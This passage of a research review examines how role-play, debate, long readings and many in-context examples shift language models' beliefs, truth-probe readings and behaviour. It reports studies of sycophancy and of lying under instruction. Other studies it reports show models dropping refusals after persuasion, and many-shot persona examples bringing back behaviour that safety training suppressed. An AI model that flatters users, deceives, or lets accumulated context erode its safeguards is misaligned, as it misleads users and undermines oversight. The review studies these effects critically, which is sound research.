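The swings during the argument between the two models favour the character account. Someone who weighs the arguments in a debate should change their mind less as it goes on, because the evidence accumulates. For their conclusion to reverse with every speech, each one would have to outweigh everything before it. A gullible listener who always believes the latest speaker would show the same pattern, so the result does not refute the belief account. But the character account predicts the swings without assuming gullibility.

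The stories are less decisive because both accounts predict little effect. On the character account, a model playing a novelist has no reason to adopt its characters' views. A model that updates on evidence should also ignore a story, since fiction is not evidence. The story about a conscious model with the same name had a somewhat larger effect, which fits the character account slightly better because the shared name makes it easier for the model to identify with the protagonist.

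The meaning of some questions also depends on who is answering. If the model is voicing a conscious character, "Yes" is the correct answer for that character to "Do you experience qualia?" The model could answer this way without changing how it represents the facts about language models. This explanation works less well for claims about chakras, because their truth doesn't depend on who is speaking.

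*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested whether playing a character is enough to reverse a truth probe's output by asking a model to play 15 historical figures, including Charles Darwin and Marie Curie. For each figure, it compared falsehoods the person would have believed, such as the claim that an aether carries light, with falsehoods on similar topics that the person would have rejected. It used a probe trained on Marks and Tegmark's statements.

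With a description of the character in its system prompt, Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as that character every time. The prompt made the probe rate falsehoods the character believed slightly higher relative to other falsehoods, but it still placed them among the false statements. Replacing the description with up to 32 biographical questions and answers in the context had a similar but weaker effect. Training the model on 300 answers in character raised the ratings of these falsehoods by only 5% of the gap between the average ratings of false and true statements. When a user challenged the trained model on one of these claims, it stood by the claim only 14% of the time, and it often backed down while staying in character.

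The probe could detect larger shifts. Sturgeon and colleagues also trained a copy of the model on bad medical advice, which is known to make models behave badly in unrelated areas. In that copy, the probe's scores for statements denying or praising historical atrocities rose by 28% of the same distance.

These findings count against the idea that any role is enough to reverse a model's representation of the facts. The DeepMind team took its readings from a "Yes" or "No" in the assistant's turn, while Sturgeon and colleagues took theirs from whole statements in the user's turn, where the model might be assessing someone else's claim. However, Sturgeon and colleagues report that moving the statements to the assistant's turn did not significantly change their results. It may matter more that the assistant commits to particular claims in a long script, but not in a short description of a character.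 The models and probes also differed, so it would help to run both methods on the same model with the same conversation.

The DeepMind team acknowledges several limits to their study. They tested only a few conversations, because each needs its own set of questions. They took their main readings after the answer, so they could not test whether the representations cause the answer. The steering experiment used activations from a different position. Asking the question may itself have changed the role the model was playing. The team did not identify the mechanism behind the shifts.

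Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) offer a possible explanation in *Representations in Motion*. They instructed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct either to answer honestly or to lie, and derived a separate truth direction for each condition at every layer. The two directions were nearly parallel in the early layers, where true and false statements first separated. From around layer 9 of 32 they diverged, becoming perpendicular and then almost opposite. The same happened when the model was told to agree with a user's wrong opinion. In this account, the model first retrieves the fact and then transforms it to suit the task. A similar rotation appeared when the model had to describe left and right from another person's viewpoint, which involves no dishonesty.

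To look for the cause, Yang and colleagues copied the average outputs of attention heads from the lying runs into the honest runs. A handful of heads in the middle layers caused most of the change in the answer and made the truth direction rotate, while the same number of randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. They conclude that the rotation and the lie probably share a cause, which is a weaker claim than saying that one causes the other.

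It is unclear whether this mechanism explains the replayed conversations. If Gemma first represented the facts about chakras correctly and then reversed them, the margin should be positive in some layers before turning negative in later ones. The DeepMind team saw the reversal in the earliest layers where their probe worked. Gemma could still represent the facts correctly in layers where the probe is too unreliable to detect it, or a long conversation may change the representation differently from how an instruction to lie does.

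### Why a behaviour persists once it has appeared

The conversations above come from hand-picked scripts. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model's behaviour in one turn generally makes the same behaviour more likely in the next. They studied wrong factual answers, refusals of sensitive or harmful requests, and sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. In one sycophancy test, a user who claims to be an expert gives a wrong answer, and the model fails if it agrees. In the other, a hesitant user gives the right answer, and the model fails if it doesn't confirm it. For each model and dataset, the team generated 100 conversations of 20 turns, with similar questions next to each other.

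They treated each conversation as a Markov chain, a process in which the chance of the next state depends only on the current one. There are two states, one in which the model shows the behaviour (+) and one in which it does not (−). The measure of persistence is the trace of the table of transition probabilities, which is the sum of the chances of staying in each state:

trace = P(+ | +) + P(− | −) = 1 + [ P(+ | +) − P(+ | −) ].

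The second form follows because P(− | −) is 1 − P(+ | −). A trace of 1 means the previous turn makes no difference. The average trace was 1.31, so on average a behaviour was 31 percentage points more likely after a turn that showed it than after one that did not.

The first three columns of figures in the next table are averages over the three models. The last column comes from a separate test on Llama, in which Simhi and colleagues compared responses to the same question after different preceding turns. The traces in that column are the sums of the two probabilities they report.

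| Behaviour and dataset | Chance after a turn with it | Chance after a turn without it | Trace | Trace with the question held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, Natural Questions | 74% | 62% | 1.13 | 1.03 |
| Wrong answer, TriviaQA | 44% | 32% | 1.12 | 1.03 |
| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 90% | 33% | 1.57 | 1.17 |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 89% | 30% | 1.59 | 1.05 |
| Sycophancy, user is right | 55% | 23% | 1.33 | 1.20 |
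| Sycophancy, user is wrong | 25% | 11% | 1.14 | 1.13 |

Similar questions can produce a trace above 1 even if the model ignores its history. A model that knows little about a subject will probably get two questions about it wrong in a row, and two similar dangerous requests will probably both be refused. When the question is held fixed, the effect is much smaller for refusals and almost disappears for factual errors. This comparison is rough, because the last column covers one model and only questions that appeared after both kinds of turn. Still, it suggests that much of the raw persistence, at least for refusals, comes from the questions and not from the model's earlier replies. The effect hardly changes for sycophancy towards a user who is wrong, so the history itself seems to matter there.

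When Simhi and colleagues put unrelated questions next to each other, the average trace fell to 1.06. They conclude that the influence of history depends on a coherent topic. We would also expect this result if similar questions had caused most of the effect. The test with fixed questions is better evidence that some of the effect is real.

Their second measure is the angle between the model's average activations in turns with the behaviour and in turns without it, taken at the first word of the reply. The angle was 34 to 67 degrees for refusal, 15 to 28 for sycophancy, and 6 to 14 for wrong answers. Across the 18 combinations of model and dataset, larger angles went with larger traces (rank correlation 0.78). When a model switched from one state to the other, its activations rotated by only 77% of this angle on average, as though some of the previous state remained. Simhi and colleagues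 call this a geometric trap.

The word "trap" suggests a cause, but the data do not establish one, as the authors accept. When neighbouring questions were unrelated, persistence nearly disappeared but the angles stayed about the same, so a large angle cannot be enough to produce persistence. The incomplete rotations may also have a simpler explanation. A model is most likely to switch on borderline questions, and its activations on those would lie between the two averages whatever came before.

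Closed models gave similar traces on the four datasets that Simhi and colleagues could use with them. GPT-5 ranged from 1.02 to 1.23 and Claude Opus 4.5 from 0.99 to 1.40. Both models had their highest value in the test where a hesitant user is right. In the open models, the influence of earlier turns declined quickly, and most of it came from the turn immediately before.

A model's earlier answer persists more strongly when a user returns to the same question. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that asking again, or agreeing with the model, almost never turned a wrong answer into a right one. In small open models such as Llama-3-8B, replying "I think that's wrong" made answers unstable without pushing them in any one direction, while stating the correct answer often led the model to adopt it. A model that repeats an error may still represent it as true, or it may only be staying consistent with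 its last reply, and we cannot tell which from its answers alone.

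## Debates and long readings that move opinions

People argue with assistants at length or give them whole books to summarise. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether such sessions change a model's opinions. They asked a model a question, had it debate, read or do research, and then asked the question again. They recorded only what the models said and did, and left internal representations to future work.

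### The arguments and the reading list

In the first half of the study, pairs of models from different developers discussed 30 safety queries and 30 moral dilemmas. A safety query is a request that a model might refuse, such as asking for a guide to giving gifts to public officials under an imaginary law that allows it. The team used only queries that one model accepted and the other refused. Language models wrote the dilemmas, based on principles from Michael Sandel's book *Justice*, and the team again picked cases where the models disagreed. In one dilemma, street artists want to hold a loud performance but have only some of the permits.

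In the debates, both models could argue in any way. In the persuasion condition, one model tried for ten rounds to change the other's opinion with an assigned technique: facts, values, social norms, empathy, or endorsements from respected people.

The second half used 51 political questions, on subjects from gun control to stock buybacks. It also used 14 texts, seven conservative and seven progressive, ranging from Machiavelli's *The Prince* to a speech by Bernie Sanders. In the reading condition, the model received up to 80,000 words of a text directly in its context. In the research condition, an agent searched the web for material about the text and summarised what it found.

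The team measured stated beliefs by making the model choose between two opposing statements and rate its agreement from 0 to 100. They measured behaviour by asking what the model would do in a given situation or by giving it a task to complete with software tools. Another model, GPT-5-mini, then judged which side the action supported.

### How many answers changed

Each cell gives the percentage of stated beliefs that changed, followed by the percentage for behaviour.

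| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |
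| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |

The persuasion column shows results for arguments based on facts. With the other four techniques, GPT-5 changed between 60.8% and 65.7% of its stated beliefs. Research had less effect than reading. Geng and colleagues attribute this to the agents keeping short excerpts and summaries instead of whole texts, partly because of copyright restrictions.

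Most of these questions have no correct answer, so we can't count how many of the changes were improvements. A good argument may warrant a new answer to a moral dilemma. A model that agrees to a request it had refused has changed its policy, but not necessarily its view of any fact. The shifts after reading are harder to justify because the models had probably learned the arguments of Machiavelli, Marx and Rawls in training, so the books contained little new evidence. The experimenters also chose which side each model would read.

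The debate figures also apply only to contested cases. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), three older models debated 1,000 everyday dilemmas in pairs, and the two models agreed from the start on most of the dilemmas.

Models that change their minds in a debate may not be responding to the arguments. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) had seven models give verdicts and then see those of their peers. Excluding ties, 96.3% of the changes went towards the majority, and every model changed its verdict at least as often in a fake debate as in a real one. Geng and colleagues' debates had only two participants, so there was no majority to join, but their study did not include a fake debate for comparison.

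### Stated beliefs move first, behaviour later

Geng and colleagues tried to persuade GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 in conversations of two to ten rounds. The models' stated beliefs changed mostly in the first rounds, while their behaviour kept changing as the conversation went on.

The researchers also cut four of the political texts to 5,000, 20,000 or 80,000 tokens. Models generally changed more answers the more they read of the two conservative books. The two progressive texts tended to change answers early or not at all. The models' answers were mostly progressive to begin with, so they had less room to move in that direction.

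Geng and colleagues suggest that a model's behaviour diverges from its stated beliefs because its actions also depend on the task's demands and on safety constraints. That seems reasonable, since a model can pick the statement its opponent has just defended without working out what it implies for a particular task.

Some of the divergence may come from the measurements. One model, acting as a city official, allowed the street artists to perform but set a noise limit and an evening cutoff. The judge, which had to choose between support and opposition, chose support, although the 0-to-100 question describes almost the same compromise as neutral. In a border-control task, a model turned away an applicant who had no documents, and the judge counted this as support for stricter immigration controls. Someone who opposes stricter controls might also turn the applicant away under the existing rules.

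Behaviour can also change without a change of opinion. In *Persuasion Propagation*, Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) tried to persuade agents built on small models about a political or social issue, then gave them unrelated web research. These agents took 56% longer and visited 16% more websites than agents that had first had a neutral conversation of the same structure. The difference was similar whether or not the agent had changed its stated view. However, agents with no earlier conversation visited about as many websites as those in the persuasion group, so the neutral conversation may have reduced activity rather than persuasion increasing it.

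### Removing the most relevant sentences

A conservative book might change a model's answer on gun control through particular facts and arguments, or through its general outlook. To separate these two effects, Geng and colleagues used an embedding model, which turns text into vectors so that passages with similar meanings lie close together. For each of ten political topics, they found the 10, 50, 100 or 200 sentences closest to it. They either replaced those sentences with a redaction mark or showed the model only those sentences.

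The table gives the percentage of stated beliefs that changed after three conservative texts. With the full text, 90.0% changed for Grok 4 and 16.7% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

| Sentences selected | Grok 4, sentences removed | Grok 4, only those sentences | DeepSeek-V3.1, sentences removed | DeepSeek-V3.1, only those sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86.7 | 76.7 | 16.6 | 10.0 |
| 50 | 83.3 | 90.0 | 10.0 | 13.3 |
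| 100 | 90.0 | 86.7 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 200 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 6.7 | 13.3 |

Removing the selected sentences hardly reduced Grok's shift. Geng and colleagues infer that the text's broader framing causes most of the shift, rather than specific information about the topic. They add that the selected sentences alone don't produce as large a change.

Grok's results don't fit the last claim. Fifty sentences changed as many answers as the whole book, and ten changed almost as many. The relevant sentences were therefore enough to cause most of the shift, even though the shift didn't depend on them. Redundancy would explain both results, because a text of 80,000 words has several thousand sentences, and an author who distrusts government will express that distrust in far more than 200 of them. DeepSeek's results don't help decide this, because three texts and ten topics give only about 30 answers per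 figure, and its full-text shift amounts to about five answers.

The selection method also misses some relevant material. A general argument for tradition bears on same-sex marriage without mentioning it, and may not be close to it in the embedding. Geng and colleagues accept that their method measures similarity of meaning, not relevance as evidence. The reading prompt also gave the title of the text and asked for a summary of the parts that "fully capture the spirit of the document". Even when 200 sentences are missing from the text, a model that has just summarised *The Conservative Mind* has written a good deal of conservative prose in its own turn. The replayed conversations in the previous section suggest that this writing could itself affect the model's opinions.

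Framing may still contribute. A better test would give the model the same facts in a neutral voice, or a conservative essay on a subject unrelated to the questions. Evidence from another setting suggests content matters too. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared models' judgments of persuasive arguments with human outcomes and found that the models gave more weight to topic overlap and signs of credibility, and less to novelty and emotional engagement.

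### How many answers would have changed anyway

A model usually picks its words with some randomness, so it can give different answers to the same question. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026), a model recommended a party to each of 6,022 survey respondents twice. The recommendation changed in 15% of cases, even though the prompt stayed the same.

Geng and colleagues tested whether the share of changed answers after reading was greater than zero, but they had no control in which they asked again without the reading. A share can't be negative, so random variation alone could pass this test if it were frequent enough. AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), an account of the study by Geng, cites these tests as evidence that the shifts are systematic rather than noise, but the tests can't show that.

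The lack of a control matters most for the debates because the team picked questions on which the model and its partner disagreed. Suppose a model refuses a query half the time. If it happens to refuse when its partner accepts, the query enters the study as a disagreement. If asked again, the model would accept half the time without hearing any argument.

Jeong and colleagues included a baseline without persuasion, and stance changes were common even there. GPT-4.1-nano changed its stance and kept the new one in 52% of baseline trials, compared with 63% to 69% after persuasion. Llama-3.1-8B did so in 87% of baseline trials and less often after persuasion. These are small models, and larger ones may well be steadier, but the raw percentage of changed answers doesn't measure the effect of an argument.

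Comparisons within Geng and colleagues' data help to separate real changes from random variation. GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its political answers after research. Unless research made its answers steadier, random variation can't account for much more than that, so most of the 13.5% it changed after reading probably reflects a real effect. By the same reasoning, reading probably had a sizeable effect on Grok and a smaller one on Claude. GPT-OSS and DeepSeek changed only about two percentage points more of their answers after reading than after research. GPT-5's and Gemini's behaviour changed about equally often after reading and after research, so those changes could be mostly random variation.

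Grok changed 51% of its stated beliefs after reading Roger Scruton's *Conservatism*, but 16% after Machiavelli's *The Prince*, a sixteenth-century book on gaining and keeping power that has little bearing on the minimum wage. Its average rating moved 54 points from its first answers after Scruton and 10 after Machiavelli. Random variation would not produce such a contrast, so Grok's shift after some of the conservative books looks real.

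The evidence from the progressive texts is weaker. They changed between 14% and 28% of Grok's choices but moved its average rating by about one point at most. Many of the changed choices may have been on questions where Grok was nearly indifferent. Movements in opposite directions could also have cancelled out, since a move away from the first answer is scored as positive and a move further towards it as negative.

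The direction of the changes is more informative than their number, but random changes can also favour one direction. Geng and colleagues report that stated beliefs moved towards the politics of the text after reading. GPT-5 initially gave conservative answers to about 22% of the questions. If it changed answers at random, more would go from progressive to conservative than the other way, because there were more progressive answers to change. Random changes could therefore explain part of a conservative shift after a conservative book, but not a progressive shift after a progressive book, which for GPT-5 was only 1.4 percentage points.

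### Tests on newer models

No one appears to have directly replicated the study on newer models, although developers have since replaced all the leading models it tested. Several 2026 studies examine parts of the question with better controls.

In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) asked models each benchmark question 20 times on its own and 20 times after 10,000 tokens of meaningless pseudo-words. To correct for random variation, they split the answers given without the pseudo-words into two groups, measured the difference between the groups, and subtracted it from the observed effect. For GPT-5.5, the remaining change in the chance of a correct answer averaged between 1.4 and 4.9 percentage points per question, depending on the benchmark. Its overall accuracy changed by less than one point because gains on some questions offset losses on others. The chance of a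 correct answer tended to change more on questions where a model was uncertain.

In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) asked 12 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, for yes-or-no verdicts on code, online comments and meals. Each item appeared ten times on its own, ten times after a history of mostly "yes" verdicts, and ten times after a history of mostly "no" verdicts. The history changed the probability of a "no" by about five percentage points on average, and by roughly twice as much for items on which the model had been uncertain. Five earlier turns had as much effect as fifty. Stated beliefs also level off early under persuasion, but here no one was making an argument.

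AIhub reports that more capable models often shift more. Geng and colleagues' data only partly support this, since GPT-5 changed fewer answers after reading than Claude or Grok. In Temkit's tests, larger models from the same developer shifted slightly less.

*Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test on political opinions, though it changed the wording of single questions instead of adding a long history. One version of a question might mention "undocumented migrants" and the other "illegal immigrants". In multiple-choice tests, GPT-6 Luna switched sides between the two versions in 20.9% of pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 did so in at most 0.9%. The team ran every prompt five times, and nine of the ten models contradicted themselves between runs in at most 8.7% of multiple-choice cases. Loaded words can therefore change some current models' answers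 without a long argument, although such words often imply a claim as well as a tone.

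## Many examples in the history and the sudden switch

In Temkit's tests, a run of one-sided verdicts changed a model's answers by only a few percentage points, and five earlier turns had as much effect as fifty. Other patterns have much larger effects. If every earlier reply in a conversation is one a narcissist would give, a model may barely change after the first few, then start to answer like a narcissist, and eventually do so almost every time.

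In-context learning is when a model picks up a task or a manner from examples in its context while its weights stay the same. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues found in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024) that many examples can also bring back behaviour that safety training had suppressed.

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) propose an equation that predicts when the switch will happen. In their main experiments, they gave models a statement and asked, "Is the following statement something you would say?" They used five personas: a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist, a moral nihilist, and someone who believes that life has no meaning. Each persona's answer was "Yes" for half the statements and "No" for the other half, so a model could not match the persona by always giving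 the same answer.

The history contained 0 to 128 of these questions, each answered as the persona would. The team then recorded the probability the model assigned to the persona's answer to a new question. They also steered the model by adding a difference-of-means vector for the persona to the activations in one layer. The steering strength is m, and a negative m pushes the model away from the persona.

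### From Bayes' rule to the equation

Let c be the concept "this speaker has the persona", c′ its opposite, and x the examples in the history. In log-odds, Bayes' rule then reads:

log [ p(c | x) / p(c′ | x) ] = log [ p(c) / p(c′) ] + log [ p(x | c) / p(x | c′) ].

The first term on the right, b, is the model's starting point before any examples, and the second is the evidence from the examples. Bigelow and colleagues assume that the probability of the persona's answer equals p(c | x), so σ(log-odds) gives the probability they measure.

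To calculate the evidence term, they assume that each answer inconsistent with a concept lowers its log-likelihood by a fixed amount. All N answers fit the persona, so c loses nothing and c′ loses N times that amount. The evidence for the persona therefore grows in proportion to N.

Real models learn less from later examples than from early ones. Earlier studies found that a model's surprise at the n-th example, measured as a negative log-probability, falls towards a floor roughly as A / n^α, with α between 0 and 1. Adding this up over N examples gives approximately

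A/1^α + A/2^α + … + A/N^α ≈ [A / (1 − α)] · N^(1−α) = γN^(1−α).

Bigelow and colleagues divide this total by N to get a discount per example, then apply the discount to the N units of evidence. The evidence term becomes γN^(1−α), where γ measures how strongly the examples count.

For steering, they assume that the log-odds of a concept depend linearly on the activations. Adding m copies of the persona vector then raises the log-odds by a·m, where a is a constant, whatever the text says. A shift that doesn't depend on the evidence has the same effect as a different prior. The full equation is

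log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α).

The persona's answer becomes the likelier one when the log-odds pass zero. Solving for N gives the crossover point:

N* = [ −(a·m + b) / γ ]^(1/(1−α)).

If a·m + b is already positive, the model favours the persona without any examples and there is no crossover.

Only part of this follows from Bayes' rule. A Bayesian who treats the examples as independent would give the hundredth as much weight as the first. The discount on later examples is based on how models are observed to behave, and α is fitted to that behavior.

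### A worked example

With b = −4, γ = 1, α = 0.5 and no steering, the log-odds are −4 + √N, which reach zero at 16 examples. Raising the prior log-odds by 1, for example by steering with a = 2 and m = 0.5, changes the total to −3 + √N and moves the crossover to 9 examples.

| Examples in the history | Log-odds with b = −4 | Probability with b = −4 | Probability with b = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.00 | 1.8% | 4.7% |
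| 1 | −3.00 | 4.7% | 11.9% |
| 4 | −2.00 | 11.9% | 26.9% |
| 9 | −1.00 | 26.9% | 50.0% |
| 15 | −0.13 | 46.8% | 70.5% |
| 16 | 0.00 | 50.0% | 73.1% |
| 17 | 0.12 | 53.1% | 75.5% |
| 36 | 2.00 | 88.1% | 95.3% |
| 100 | 6.00 | 99.8% | 99.9% |

Without examples, the higher prior makes a difference of only three percentage points, which an experimenter could easily overlook. But it reduces the number of examples needed for the switch from 16 to 9. Two more increases of the same size would reduce that number to 4 and then to 1.

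The effect of one more turn depends on where the conversation already is. With b = −4, the sixteenth example raises the probability by 3.2 percentage points and the hundredth by about 0.01. The approximate change per example is

p(1 − p) · γ(1 − α)N^(−α).

The factor p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5 and close to zero when the model is nearly certain either way. If the prior is low enough, the factor is also close to zero far below the crossover. With b = −8, the crossover is at 64 examples. The first example raises the probability from 0.03% to 0.09%, while the sixty-fourth adds 1.6 percentage points.

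With b = −4, the first example adds 2.9 percentage points, nearly as much as the sixteenth, because the earliest examples carry the most evidence. The probability also rises gradually, taking 32 turns to go from 12% to 88%. The visible answer can still change suddenly. A model that always gives its likelier answer would reject the persona's view at 15 examples and adopt it at 17, although the underlying probability would have changed by only six points. Graphs with a logarithmic axis for the number of examples also make the rise look steeper.

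### How well the equation fits

Bigelow and colleagues fitted a, b, γ and α separately for each model and dataset. To test the fit, they left out the results for about three neighbouring steering strengths at a time, fitted the equation to the rest, and predicted the ones left out. They did this for three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and later for one with 70 billion.

They tried two other kinds of task. One used traits that models already tend to claim, such as an interest in science. The other was sentiment analysis of financial news with the labels switched around, so the model had to learn from the examples what "positive", "neutral" and "negative" now meant.

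| Model and task | Correlation with held-out probabilities | Correlation with observed crossover points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, five personas | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, five personas | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B, five personas | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, personas | 0.98 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, traits it already claims | 0.87 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, switched sentiment labels | 0.96 | – |

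The 70-billion-parameter model adopted the personas after only a few examples. The sentiment task needed many more examples than the personas did.

These correlations are high for an equation with four parameters. With the crossover result, someone who has measured a model at several steering strengths can predict roughly how many examples the model will need to switch at another strength. The test is easier than it sounds, though, because most of the strengths left out lay between strengths used for fitting, and every history length from 0 to 128 appeared in the fitting data. It therefore doesn't show that the equation can predict what happens in long conversations from data on short ones.

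Arora and colleagues did test that using a related Bayesian formula and small models trained on artificial text. They fitted the first 5% of each learning curve and predicted the rest. The Bayesian formula had an average error of 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the best of three non-Bayesian formulas. But when they fitted whole curves from seven real models, all four formulas did about equally well, with average errors between 0.160 and 0.168. Arora and colleagues conclude that a Bayesian account is compatible with how the models behave, but do not claim to have proved it.

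An S-shaped response to steering is weak evidence for a belief. If steering changes the gap between the model's scores for "Yes" and "No" in proportion to its strength, the response will be S-shaped whether or not the model represents anything like a belief about personas. The finding that the effects of steering and examples add together is more informative, since they could have interfered with each other.

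In Llama-3.1-8B, the additive pattern held only for steering strengths between about −3 and 3 for three of the personas, and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the other two. Beyond some strength, the model's answers drifted towards chance, even after a long run of examples. Steering worked in only one or a few layers, and in some models, such as phi-4-mini, it had no clear effect.

### Averages, two concepts and behaviour

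Bigelow and colleagues fitted the equation to averages, each taken over 100 randomly chosen histories of the same length. They acknowledge that it fits these averages better than the raw data. A smooth average can hide abrupt changes. For example, if half of all conversations switch at 5 examples and half at 40, the average is 50% between those points, even though no single conversation is at 50%. The crossover point is therefore a forecast for many conversations taken together, and any one conversation could switch much earlier or later.

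The equation also allows only two concepts, the persona and everything else. This suits a yes-or-no questionnaire, but a real conversation might fit a novelist, a satirist and a true believer equally well, and evidence against one would then shift probability to the others. The sentiment task has three labels, but it still involves only two rules for using them.

A third objection is that the team inferred the "belief" in the equation from behaviour, by assuming that it equals the model's answer probabilities. Under the character reading of the replayed conversations, the examples would change the model's estimate of who is speaking but not its estimate of the facts. The sentiment task looks like a case of this. A model that learns to label good news "negative" has learned how this conversation uses the word, much as Gemma did on opposite day, and it may still represent the news as good.

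This also affects whether the update is warranted. As with the praise of chakras, thirty narcissistic answers are strong evidence that the thirty-first will be narcissistic too, but they aren't evidence about anything outside the conversation.

### Narrow examples and unrelated answers

The persona experiments tested models on the same kind of question that filled the history. Sturgeon and colleagues also tested whether narrow examples change answers to unrelated questions. They gave Llama 3.3 70B biographical questions and answers that never named the character, then asked it who it was and open questions such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Five of the 15 characters were invented types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. Another model judged the replies.

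| Biographical examples | Adopts the identity | Open answers in character, 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 5.3 |
| 4 | 0.3% | 3.2 |
| 6 | 10.4% | 4.9 |
| 10 | 25.1% | 13.1 |
| 20 | 46.9% | 28.4 |
| 32 | 50.4% | 30.4 |

Biographical details changed what the model said about truth and power, though less than an explicit description of the character in the system prompt, which scored 59.0. The open answers began to change slightly later than the identity did.

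The model adopted the most famous characters in 80% to 100% of its replies and the most obscure in none. A curve fitted to the average across characters would put the crossover at about 32 examples, which describes neither group. The obscure characters may need more examples, or the model may have no concept of them to switch to. In the second case the equation doesn't apply, because it predicts that enough examples will eventually bring out any persona.

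The probe readings help address the objection about behaviour. After 32 examples, the probe's scores for falsehoods the character believed rose by 0.46 relative to other falsehoods, compared with 0.86 using the system prompt. This increase appeared for all 15 characters, including those whose identity the model never adopted. Neutral facts and facts mixed from several characters did not have the same effect.

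The probe's output can therefore shift a little without a switch in behaviour. The model can also adopt a character fully without rating the character's false beliefs as true, so p(c | x) in the equation is not the model's confidence in what the persona believes.

### Whether in-context learning is Bayesian

The equation is modeled on Bayes' rule, and researchers disagree about whether models follow that rule when they learn from examples. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) devised a test that doesn't require knowing the model's prior. They imagine a drug company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and asks a language model to invent the other 50. Because the invented patients add no new information, the model's average prediction over many runs should stay the same, though it may change in a single run.

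This is the martingale property. For outcomes Z and n real observations, it requires

p(Z_(n+1) = z | first n) = p(Z_(n+k) = z | first n) for every k.

A coin example shows how a Bayesian satisfies this condition. Suppose the Bayesian starts out treating every bias of the coin as equally likely, then sees two heads in three flips. The estimated probability of heads on the next flip is now 3/5. An imagined next flip comes up heads with probability 3/5, which raises the estimate to 4/6, or tails with probability 2/5, which lowers it to 3/6. The average of the new estimates is 3/5 × 4/6 + 2/5 × 3/6 = 3/5, the same as before.

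Falck and colleagues ran the test on models from Llama-2-7B to GPT-4. After 50 real coin flips, most models passed when they had to imagine 25 more, with GPT-4 the main exception, but failures became common when they had to imagine 100. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed a version about patients with a symptom and a disease. In a separate test, the uncertainty of Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly with extra data than a Bayesian's would. The team concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

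That conclusion holds for a Bayesian who knows that the order of the observations doesn't matter. Order may matter when predicting text, because a list in a real document may change its pattern or end. Falck and colleagues chose small artificial datasets so that they would know the right answer, and the models they tested are now old.

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) found in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* that models started with biased expectations about coins but updated in a broadly Bayesian way. In Bigelow's terms, the errors were mostly in b.

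Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that models break the rule and ask how much this worsens their predictions. They measured prediction error in bits, on a scale where guessing a fair coin flip gives an error of one bit. After 256 examples of a two-symbol sequence, the error of Qwen2.5-7B was 0.020 bits higher than a Bayesian's, and that of the 14-billion-parameter version was 0.011 bits higher. The team traced the sensitivity to order to how models encode each token's position. Small models they trained without position encoding gave the same prediction for every order.

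An arbitrary order can do more harm outside such simple sequences, though how much seems to depend on the model. Chlon and colleagues shuffled the passages that models read before answering factual questions, and found that averaging over the orders improved Qwen's score about ten times as much as Llama's.

Multiple-choice questions allow a version of the martingale test closer to ordinary use. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in the context. Its probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then settled. Kim and colleagues suggest that the settled probabilities are the model's true belief, which it can't reach immediately.

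Their own accuracy figures make this doubtful. On commonsense questions, the model scored 78% when asked directly and 50% when the team took its answer from the long list of repeats. Accuracy returned to 78% when they started the list with five answers the model had given independently. The repetition had apparently led the model to a stable but worse set of probabilities. Kim and colleagues do warn that the martingale property is necessary but not sufficient for Bayesian reasoning, and that a stable belief may be false. They also reduced the drift by training the model to make its first answers match its later ones.

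The same property can reveal a model that entrenches its existing beliefs. If a reasoner responds only to evidence, its current belief shouldn't predict which way that belief will change next. *Martingale Score* (2025) measures departures from this by testing whether a model's prior belief predicts how the belief changes as it reasons. A model that keeps moving towards what it already believed would score badly, even if each step looked sensible.

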